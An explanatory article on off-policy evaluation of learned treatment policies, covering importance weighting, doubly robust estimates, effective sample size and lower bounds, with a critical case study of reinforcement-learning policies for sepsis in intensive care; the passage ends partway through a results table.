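# Keeping learned decision policies close to observed practice: overlap, variance and safety

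## Logged decisions, overlap and the variance of a value estimate

A decision policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which of two drugs to give a patient with certain test results. Hospitals and courts keep records of their decisions and what happened afterwards, and a computer can search those records for a policy that might have done better. Before anyone adopts the new policy, someone has to estimate how well it would work. Often the only evidence is more records of the same kind, made by people who were following a different policy. Researchers call estimating a policy's value from such records *off-policy evaluation*. Its difficulty depends on how much the two policies differ.

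In its simplest form a record holds a situation $x$ (age, blood pressure, diagnoses), the action $a$ that somebody took, and an outcome $r$, for instance 1 if the patient lived and 0 if not. The *behaviour policy* $\mu(a\mid x)$ is past practice written as probabilities: how often decision-makers chose action $a$ in situation $x$. The *learned policy* $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the candidate that came out of the computer. Its *value* is the average outcome that would follow if it made all the decisions,

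$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x,a)$ is the average outcome of action $a$ in situation $x$. The trouble is that each record holds the outcome of one action only. Nobody observed how the patient on drug A would have done on drug B.

Take a hospital with 1,000 records and two drugs. Its doctors gave drug B to 10% of patients and drug A to the rest, without regard to how sick anyone was, and 70% of patients survive on drug B. The learned policy gives B to everyone. (In a real log $\mu$ differs from one kind of patient to the next, but the arithmetic is the same.)

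### Reweighting the records

One remedy is to count each record more or less heavily according to how typical it is of the learned policy. The *importance weight* of a record is $w_i=\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$, and importance sampling estimates the value as

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i .$$

In the hospital, records with drug B have weight 10 and records with drug A have weight 0, so each patient on B stands in for ten. To see why this comes out right on average, fix a situation $x$ and average $w\,r$ over the actions that the doctors took there:

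$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a).$$

The behaviour policy cancels, and averaging over situations gives $V(\pi)$. That is all "unbiased" means here.

The cancellation fails for any action that the learned policy may take but that never occurred in observed practice, because there is no record to reweight. The *support* condition rules this out. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) requires support only for actions the learned policy may take. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which every treatment has some minimum probability in every situation.

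The derivation also assumes that $\bar r(x,a)$ in the records equals what would happen if the learned policy chose $a$. This assumption fails if the doctors gave B to patients who looked stronger in some way that nobody recorded. The problem is called unmeasured *confounding*, and a study of stroke treatment, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), is named after it. More records make the estimate more precise but do not correct this error. Analysts can look for gaps in support, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistic can confirm that every confounder has been measured. Judging that takes knowledge of the disease and of how doctors decide.

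Being right on average is a weak virtue. Suppose that by luck 110 patients got drug B instead of 100, and that 77 of them lived. Survival among them is exactly 70%, yet importance sampling returns $10\times 77/1000$, or 77%. *Weighted importance sampling* repairs this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The estimate is now $770/1100$, or 70%. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) drops from 8.1 percentage points to about 4.6. In general, this method introduces a small bias that shrinks as records accumulate. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the step-by-step version as the most practical point estimate in the importance-sampling family.

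A weighted average can mislead, though. It always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, so it looks plausible even when one weight is so large that the estimate is nearly a single patient's outcome. It also doesn't show when support fails. If the learned policy would give half the patients an untried drug C, their records all have weight zero and the estimate reflects only the survival of the other half.

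### Estimates that lean on a model

The alternative to reweighting is prediction. For a single decision, an analyst fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the outcome and averages its predictions over the actions that the learned policy would choose, a procedure called the direct method:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

Treatment usually involves several decisions, and then the analyst needs the long-run outcome of each action, supposing that the learned policy takes over afterwards. *Fitted Q-evaluation*, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced, builds up that prediction in rounds. Write $s$ for the patient's state at one decision, $s'$ for the state at the next, $r$ for the reward in between and $\gamma$ for a discount on later rewards. Start from any function $Q_0$. In round $k$, compute for every record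 the target

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a),$$

fit $Q_k$ by regressing these targets on the recorded states and actions, and repeat. After the last round, average $Q_K$ over the patients' first states and the actions that the learned policy would take there. (Le and colleagues wrote the method with costs; *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives the version with rewards.)

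This method has no weights that could become very large, but it can go wrong through the term $Q_{k-1}(s',a)$ when nobody took action $a$ in a state like $s'$. The regression then extrapolates a value, which enters the next round's targets as if it were data. Jiang and Li regard the resulting bias as hard to quantify from the records, which makes sense because the model is least reliable where there are no data to check it against.

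*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared fitted Q-evaluation's scores with the returns that 20 policies earned on each of 32 tasks. The average correlation was 0.01, so the scores were almost no help in ranking the policies. Penalizing suspiciously high extrapolated values raised the average correlation to 0.37. All the policies came from one learning method, so the result shows that the estimate can fail badly but is weaker evidence of how it usually performs.

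The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the model predicts 70% survival on drug B, each survivor on B adds a correction of $10\times0.3$ and each death subtracts $10\times0.7$. Importance sampling would have added 10 for each survivor and nothing for each death. The standard error is again 4.6 points. A plain average over the hundred or so patients who took B would be equally precise, because the other patients' outcomes in this log provide no information about B.

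The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct. Poor overlap weakens both protections. If no record has positive weight, the estimate is just the model's prediction. If two or three records have enormous weights, the correction to that prediction is mostly noise. Gottesman and colleagues observed in their sepsis data that the model's overly optimistic predictions carried over to the estimate. A common remedy is to cap the weights. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, found in their simulations that well-chosen caps made a large difference when the weights occasionally took extreme values. Capping reduces variance but adds some bias, which arises in the cases where the learned policy differs from observed practice.

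Every weighted formula needs the probabilities $\mu$, which hospitals do not record, so analysts must estimate them. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average error of only 0.06 in these probabilities could throw the value estimate off by more than 50% in a simulated 15-step navigation task. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) ran a benchmark of one-off decisions about whom to treat under a budget. Replacing the true $\mu$ with an estimate raised the share of test settings in which importance sampling failed from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, but left the doubly robust estimate almost unchanged.

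Analysts must also evaluate a policy on different records from those used to train it, because a policy tuned to one set of patients looks too good on them. When Li held out data for the outcome model but not for the policy, the estimates were more optimistic than when no data were held out. Splitting the data before learning the policy reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but the estimate then describes the learning procedure, averaged over its splits, rather than the single policy trained on all the data.

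### Distance and effective sample size

A single number summarises how uneven the weights are. The *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as one record takes over. It ties precision directly to the distance between the two policies. Under the behaviour policy the average weight is $\sum_a \mu\cdot\pi/\mu=1$. The average squared weight is

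$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \mu\,\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\mu(a\mid x)}\Big]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The last term, the chi-squared divergence, is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions; here it is just the variance of the weights. In a large log the weights sum to about $n$ and their squares to about $n\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, so

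$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

For the hospital that gave drug B to 10% of its 1,000 patients:

| Learned policy gives B to | Weight of a B record | Weight of an A record | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 900 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

With two actions the divergence is $(p-q)^2/\big(q(1-q)\big)$, where $p$ is the learned policy's share of B and $q$ is the share in observed practice. The gap is squared, so small departures from practice add little divergence. The same gap produces a much larger divergence when B was rare, because $q$ is in the denominator. If the doctors had used B for 1% of patients, a policy of always giving it would have an effective sample size of 10.

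Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, proved that the $\chi^2$ divergence determines how large a sample an evaluator needs. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of weighted importance sampling with $n$ samples is at most $4(1+\chi^2)/n$. But if the two distributions move apart and $n$ grows clearly more slowly than $1+\chi^2$, the estimate will almost certainly be badly wrong for some bounded outcome.

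Many learned policies are deterministic, naming one action per patient. Li notes that this does not by itself violate support. The formula becomes $n/\mathbb{E}[1/q(x)]$, where $q(x)$ is now the probability of that action in observed practice, and a few small values of $q$ can dominate the expectation. Suppose practice matches the policy half the time for 90% of patients and 2% of the time for the other 10%. About 452 of 1,000 records match the policy, but the effective sample size is only 147, because two of those records have a weight of 50 each and account for a tenth of the total weight. Even with weights capped at 50 in Li's benchmark, the median effective sample size fell from 56% to 19% of the log as the logged actions moved away from the policy's choices. Under the most sharply peaked logging, the failure rate of importance sampling rose from 8% to 32%.

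*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same collapse outside medicine. The learned policy returns the best-scoring of $N$ answers from a language model, and the effective sample falls from 3,973 questions at $N=1$ to about 25 at $N=256$.

The effective sample size has limits as a warning. It ignores the outcomes, so it cannot fully describe precision for any particular outcome, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) points out. For example, if every patient survived whatever the drug, weighted importance sampling would be exact at any effective sample size. In Li's benchmark, the effective sample size separated risky logs from safe ones fairly well but was weak at ranking candidate policies within a single log, and a bad estimate of $\mu$ could reverse the relationship, so that large effective samples went with large errors. *Confounding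 Masquerading as Improvement* cites 10% of the records as a common minimum. A fixed percentage is an odd choice, because it means 100 records in a log of 1,000 and 100,000 in a log of a million.

### Sequences of decisions

When a record holds $H$ decisions, its weight is a product over all of them,

$$\rho_{1:H}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and importance sampling multiplies the record's total reward by it. A step-wise version, $\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}\,r_t$, weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it; the weighted form divides $\rho_{1:t}$ by its average across the records. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, as with daily blood sugar, and does nothing when the only outcome is survival at the end. Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimate by applying the one-decision correction at every step, working backwards from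 the last:

$$\hat V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma \hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the weight of step $t$ alone, $\hat V_t$ is the running estimate from that step onwards, and $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ and $\hat V(s_t)$ are the model's predictions for the action taken and for the learned policy.

The weight of a record is a product over its decisions, so its variance grows quickly with the number of decisions. For a deterministic policy, a single mismatch sets the weight of the whole record to zero. In a set of 3,855 records with 13 decisions each, a policy that matches practice with probability 0.8 at every step matches a whole record with probability $0.8^{13}\approx0.055$, which leaves about 212 records with a non-zero weight. At 0.6 the probability is 0.0013, and about 5 records remain. Gottesman and colleagues found just 25 patients with a non-zero weight in a sepsis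 test set of roughly these dimensions.

Policies that randomise avoid weights of zero, but their mean squared weight still grows with the number of decisions. If it is $c$ at every step, it is $c^H$ for a sequence of $H$ steps. Moving from 10% to 20% use of drug B reduced the hospital's effective sample by a tenth for one decision. Over 13 such decisions, it reduces the sample by three quarters ($1.11^{13}\approx3.9$). Moving to 50% raises the mean squared weight to $2.78^{13}$, about 586,000, so the hospital would need over half a million records to learn as much as from one patient treated under the new policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also find exponential growth. They show that the sample needed is about $\exp(D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance that adds up from step to step.

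### What no estimator can escape

The discussion so far concerns particular formulas. Lower bounds limit how much a better formula could improve the estimate. These bounds are usually worst-case: for any estimator an analyst picks, there is some possible world, consistent with the stated assumptions, in which its error is at least as large as the bound.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, took the simplest case, a single recurring situation with average outcomes between 0 and $R_{\max}$. They proved that the worst-case mean squared error is at least a quarter of the larger of

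$$R_{\max}^2\,\max_{S}\,\pi(S)^2\,\Pr(\text{no record of any action in }S)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac1n\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}\,\sigma^2(a),$$

where $S$ ranges over sets of actions and $\sigma^2(a)$ is the variance of the outcome under action $a$. The expression on the left measures ignorance. If practice uses a treatment for one patient in 1,000, a log of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no case of it. For a policy that always uses the treatment, the root-mean-squared error then cannot be guaranteed below 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If practice never uses it the floor is 0.5, which is what an analyst gets by guessing the midpoint, and a larger log does not help.

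The expression on the right is the noise in the outcomes multiplied by $\pi^2/\mu$. For the policy of always giving drug B, it equals $10\times0.21/1000$, whose square root is 4.6 points. The factor of a quarter disappears in large samples, so weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate already reached the lower bound in that example. Plain importance sampling has an additional term that depends on the size of the outcomes, which raised its error to 8.1 points. Li and colleagues left open whether any estimator comes within a fixed constant of the best possible error, and *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) later gave such an estimator.

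Patients, however, do not recur. Wang and colleagues considered situations so varied that no two records share one, without assuming that the outcome model becomes accurate as data accumulate. Given enough records for the theorem to apply, the worst-case mean squared error is at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2\sigma^2]+\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n}.$$

The second term remains even if outcomes have no randomness. The constant 700 is an artefact of the proof and can't be used to calculate an error bar, but the scaling matters. The error grows with the mean squared weight for every estimator, and importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate already achieve that rate. A model that converges to the truth would remove the second term, but the assumption that it converges would have to be defended.

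For sequences, Jiang and Li showed that if nothing short of the full history describes a patient, the variance of any unbiased estimator is, per record, at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\big].$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the true value of continuing from state $s_t$, and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is its variance given everything up to the previous decision. The bound again contains the squared product of weights, and even a doubly robust estimate with a perfect model can only match it. Suppose the odds of survival are still 70 to 30 after the last of 13 decisions. For the earlier policy that agrees with practice 60% of the time, no unbiased estimate from 3,855 records can then have a standard error below about 20 percentage points. At 80% agreement, the minimum is about 3 points.

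Stronger assumptions can avoid this exponential growth in error. One is that the process is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Under that assumption, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight states by how often each policy visits them instead of weighting whole sequences. For such methods with a finite number of states, Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, report a mean squared error of order $H^3/n$, which is polynomial in $H$. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that if the rules of the process also stay fixed over time, policies far from observed practice can be evaluated even from one long sequence. If the rules change over time, they find evaluation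 feasible only for policies close to practice.

These gains depend on how the state is defined. An analyst can make any process Markov by defining the state as the whole history, but *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the bound then returns to its non-Markov level. The gains come from treating patients with different histories as alike, and judging whether they are alike requires medical knowledge.

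### Different, unsupported, hard to evaluate

Differing from practice, lacking support in the logged decisions and being impossible to evaluate precisely are three separate properties of a learned policy. If doctors split evenly between drugs A and B, a policy of always giving B changes half their decisions, but no weight exceeds 2 and the effective sample size is 500 out of 1,000. The estimate can be much less precise for a policy that is almost identical to practice. Suppose a policy follows practice for 95% of patients and gives the other 5% a treatment that practice chose for one such patient in a thousand. The effective sample size is then about 20 out of 1,000.

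That last policy has support, which is a yes-or-no property. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) checks whether clinicians ever took the action in a comparable state, and separately uses effective sample size to measure the degree of overlap. Passing the check means only that a large enough log would give an accurate estimate of the policy's value.

A lack of support does not always make the estimate of a policy's average value imprecise. A policy that sends 1% of patients to an untried drug can shift overall survival by at most one percentage point, which is why $\pi(S)$ appears squared in the bound of Li and colleagues. An evaluator may therefore know the policy's value quite precisely but have no evidence about how the drug would affect the patients who would get it.

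### The safety argument for staying close

The argument for keeping a learned policy near practice has three premises:

1. Nobody should deploy a policy that they cannot show to be safe.
2. From the records alone, they can show this only for policies near practice.
3. Practice is a tolerable fallback.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo. Jiang and Li tested a rule of this kind. It picks the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence bound, an approach known as pessimism, and keeps current practice if no bound exceeds the value of current practice. In their simulation the learned policies were mostly good, but with importance sampling the rule missed much of the available gain because it could not accept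 policies far from practice. The doubly robust estimate was more precise, so the rule could accept more of them.

To evaluate a learned policy from the records alone, "near" observed practice has to mean good overlap with it, which a count of changed decisions does not measure. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried," and they advise researchers to stay with policies similar to physicians' own. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one way to do this, which is to define the learned policy as a deviation from the behaviour policy so that overlap is secured by design. Researchers can also use a randomised trial to justify a policy that they could not justify from the records alone.

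A policy close to observed practice can still be worse than that practice, though evaluators have a fair chance of detecting this from the records. Closeness does limit how much worse or better the policy can be. If it changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions at each of $H$ steps, the average outcome can change by at most $H\varepsilon$ times the outcome's range.

The argument depends heavily on the fallback premise, which gets the least attention. Evaluators know the value of current practice better than that of any other policy, since every weight is 1, but a precise estimate doesn't make a bad outcome tolerable. Keeping current practice is also a decision, yet under the first premise no one has to show that it is safe. This exemption seems reasonable for doctors choosing among established drugs, but it is much harder to defend where people are complaining about the practice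 itself.

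## Sepsis treatment in intensive care: a learned policy judged on 25 patients

Sepsis is a severe infection that has begun to damage the patient's organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree on how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when. Extra fluid may improve blood pressure within hours but harm the organs days later, so a doctor who watches the monitor does not necessarily learn what helps patients survive. *Reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, is meant to solve problems of this kind.

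Most of the research discussed here uses MIMIC, a database of admissions to a Boston hospital, and a common set-up. Researchers divide each stay into four-hour intervals and describe the patient in each interval by almost 50 measurements. They sort fluid doses into five levels (none and the four quartiles of the doses doctors gave) and do the same for vasopressors, so the policy chooses among 25 actions every four hours. The reward is zero until the end of the record, when it is +100 if the patient survived (usually for 90 days) and −100 if not. This set-up is close to the worst case for importance weights because each record has up to 20 decisions and a single outcome at the end.

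### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made the problem widely known. Their system, the AI Clinician, learned from 80% of 17,083 admissions. They grouped the four-hour snapshots into 750 clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and counted how often each action led from one state to another. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could recommend only treatments that doctors had used fairly regularly. An algorithm then found the action with the best expected return in each state.

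Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling. To keep a single mismatch from reducing a patient's weight to zero, they softened the policy so that it takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. They built 500 such policies from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound, a form of pessimism. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimate of its value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy.

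The learned policy's estimated value of 84.5 implies very few deaths. Rewards lose 1% of their value per interval, so a survivor with a full 72-hour record counts for 84.3, and one with a shorter record for somewhat more. At 14 intervals per stay, an average of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 2%, and no mix of stay lengths can bring that mortality above about 8%. The same calculation gives about 18% for the doctors' 56.9, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in those hospitals. The estimate needs close scrutiny because it implies that adjusting two familiar drugs would prevent at least half of all deaths in a disease for which, the paper notes, 10 to 15 years of new treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

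Softening the policy keeps more patients in the sample, but the patients it adds hardly affect the result. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common action would. The rule about rare transitions has a similar weakness, since it provides support without much overlap. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that in 513 of the 750 states doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The reply offered this as evidence of safety, and it is some evidence for a single decision. But an action that doctors choose 5% of the time has a weight of 20, and three such actions in a row give a weight of 8,000. In the other 237 states, doctors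 chose the recommended action even less often.

The original paper also reports a test in which the AI policy was held fixed and the doctors' behaviour policy was re-estimated from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the AI stayed above the upper bound for the doctors only 66.4% of the time.

### What remained of 3,855 patients

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, examined a policy of the same kind in the same year. They had 19,275 patients and again used 750 clusters. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the remaining 3,855.

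On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight. These were the patients whose doctors had done what the learned policy would have done at every interval of the stay. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 intervals, or a little over two days, in the data as a whole. A short stay gives the doctor and the policy fewer chances to disagree, so the estimate came from patients whose stays were typically much shorter than average.

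The 25 is a count of non-zero weights, though Gottesman and colleagues call it an effective sample size. The usual formula gives 25 only if all 25 weights are equal, and here they could be very unequal. Suppose doctors take the recommended action 30% of the time in every state. A patient whose treatment matches the policy for three intervals then has a weight of 37, and one whose treatment matches for 13 has a weight of about six million. If whole stays are weighted this way, one long stay outweighs the other 24 patients combined, and the effective sample size is close to 1.

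A policy with one fixed action per state can lose most of the patients even when it stays as close to practice as possible. Gottesman and colleagues showed this by evaluating the policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state. It kept 167 of the 3,855 patients, with stays averaging 6 intervals. The other 96% dropped out because their doctors did not always choose the most common action. A policy that chose each action as often as the doctors did in each state would have kept all 3,855.

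The value estimates were poor, as expected from these counts. The unweighted forms of importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights brought the estimates back into range but left them widely scattered. The learned policy appeared to be better than the doctors under the weighted doubly robust estimator, but not under weighted importance sampling, which uses no model of the outcome.

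The model accounts for the difference, since its optimism carries over to the doubly robust estimate. With a 5% discount per interval and stays of 13 intervals, a mortality rate of $m$ corresponds to a value of roughly

$$V\approx 0.95^{13}\big(100(1-m)-100m\big).$$

The actual mortality of 21% gives a value of 30, which agrees with the estimate for the doctors. If nobody died, the value would be 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

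This optimism comes from combinations of doses that were rarely tried. If doctors gave a combination to six patients in a given state and all six recovered, the model treats it as nearly perfect. The algorithm searches for such combinations in every state, and the errors add up over the stay. Checking the model against past practice does not reveal the problem. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays in which virtual patients received the doctors' treatments, and the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, when the true figure was 22.5%. The match is close, but it tests the model on the decisions for which it has the most data, while the learned policy's value depends on the other decisions.

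### Why treating nobody scored best

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated some clearly bad policies. Under weighted importance sampling, the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than all the others, including the doctors' own.

Only patients who received neither drug at any point can match this policy, and these patients were less ill to begin with. In theory the weights should correct for that, but a weighted average leaves out kinds of patient with no matching record, and the records held few, if any, very sick patients who went untreated. The estimate was therefore the survival rate of people who had not needed the drugs.

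Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician, found the same pattern in its published results, where the zero-drug policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug score is an artefact of selecting healthy patients. They denied that their own policy had benefited from it, because that policy prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do and would have looked very different if it had been biased towards untreated patients. This fairly answers the narrowest form of the objection, but patients who match a policy can be unrepresentative in other ways, as the 15-hour stays in the other group's analysis show. The reply reports how often doctors chose the recommended action in each state, but it omits the figures needed to settle the question, which are how many patients matched for a whole stay and how the weights were distributed.

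A similar artefact affects the learning algorithm. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ failure scores. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively and many of them die, so aggressive treatment gets a low estimated value. Almost none go untreated, so the data contain almost no bad results to lower the estimated value of minimal treatment, and the algorithm selects it.

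Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. Their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas doctors had given them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted across several changes of algorithm. The researchers did not conclude that the doctors were wrong, because families and doctors often decide together to stop aggressive treatment. The training data did not include those decisions, so the algorithm could not distinguish a choice to let someone die in comfort from a failure to treat.

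Imitating the doctors more closely does not fix this, because the policy will also copy their withdrawal of treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this failure "toxic mimicry" and argues that neither the accuracy of the imitation nor fitted Q-evaluation can detect it. It proposes instead to alter a patient's measurements and check whether the recommendation changes as treatment guidelines say it should. To avoid learning from withdrawn treatment, the AI Clinician study excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the record ended and died within a day. These criteria are a guess at whose treatment had been withdrawn. The guess may be reasonable, but if it misses some of those patients, a policy kept close to practice can still learn to withdraw treatment.

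### The U-curve check

Because value estimates are so fragile, researchers have looked for a more direct check. They plot mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If the policy is good, they reason, mortality should be lowest among patients whose doctors happened to agree with it, and should rise on either side of zero in a U shape. Komorowski and colleagues found this pattern in the 128 hospitals, and their abstract presents as a main result that mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the AI's.

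Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy and got a clear U-shaped curve. They then drew it for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Both curves were similar to the first, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the distance from its recommendation is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with distance whether or not the drugs help.

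The random policy passes because of the way researchers group the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so quartiles of the non-zero doses cover very uneven ranges. In one version of the data, the typical fluid doses in the five groups are 0, 40, 94, 315 and 950 millilitres per four hours. If a patient received 950, the gap between the recommended and received doses is 950 for a policy that recommended 0 and 856 for one that recommended 94. These are nearly the same point on a plot that runs to 1,000 or more. Unless a policy recommends the top group, its plot is therefore roughly a plot of mortality against the dose received, and the policy has little effect on it.

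Averaging weakens the check further. The AI Clinician's plot used each patient's average gap over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more than the policy recommended and later a litre less counts as having followed it perfectly, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their reply. They redrew the plot with absolute differences, which removes this flaw but not the link between dose and severity.

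Testing on a second set of hospitals does not help here, although it is normally good practice. Sicker patients receive larger doses at every hospital, so the U will appear in the second set too.

### The advice to stay near practice

Because of these results, Gottesman and colleagues advise staying with actions that doctors took and policies similar to the doctors' own. Besides the shortage of usable weights, they point out that algorithms misjudge rare actions, usually by overestimating their benefit. Old records also can't reveal a brilliant treatment that no doctor ever tried, but they do contain many decisions of varying quality. An algorithm might help doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments" by picking out the better decisions.

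This advice needs qualifying, because the policy that always took the most common action was similar to the doctors in the ordinary sense and was still hard to evaluate, as Gottesman and colleagues' own figure of 167 patients shows. Similarity helps when the policy also keeps some of the doctors' variety. Gottesman and colleagues suggest this too, proposing that a policy recommend several treatments, each with its own level of confidence, and let the doctor choose. This makes evaluation easier and leaves room for clinical judgement. It also changes what is being evaluated, because the value estimate then assumes that doctors will choose among the options in the stated proportions, which cannot be checked from the old records.

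Some later researchers followed the advice by building policies from the most common treatments. Nanayakkara and colleagues moved in the same direction by cutting the 25 actions to nine so that the data would cover each one. They also shortened the time between decisions from four hours to one, which suits bedside practice better but makes the sequences four times as long. The longer sequences are a problem for whole-stay weights, because a policy that agrees with doctors 90% of the time matches every decision in about a quarter of stays with 13 decisions, but in only 0.4% of stays with 52.

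Gottesman and colleagues also suggested checking the distribution of the weights before trusting any estimate, asking clinicians whether the recommendations make sense, and using these methods to propose small changes that merit further study. The AI Clinician's developers took a similar view of their system, describing it in 2019 as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and calling for prospective trials.

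### Random policies that beat the doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough later test of these evaluation methods in *Position*, a paper that calls for a critical reassessment of the field. They compared ten policies on the sepsis data using nine measures, three definitions of reward, 13 groups of patients and five random seeds, for 17,550 evaluations in total. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one from a network trained to imitate the doctors. The other five used no information about the patient. For example, one chose uniformly at random among the 25 actions, and another drew actions at random in the same proportions as doctors had used them overall.

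The table gives some of the results for a reward based on an early-warning score. This reward subtracts an amount for every interval of abnormal vital signs and 1 for death, so values closer to zero are better. The doctors' patients averaged −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in doctors' overall proportions | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| Random, uniform | −3.84 | −0.35 |
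| Never treat | −4.58 | −1.55 |
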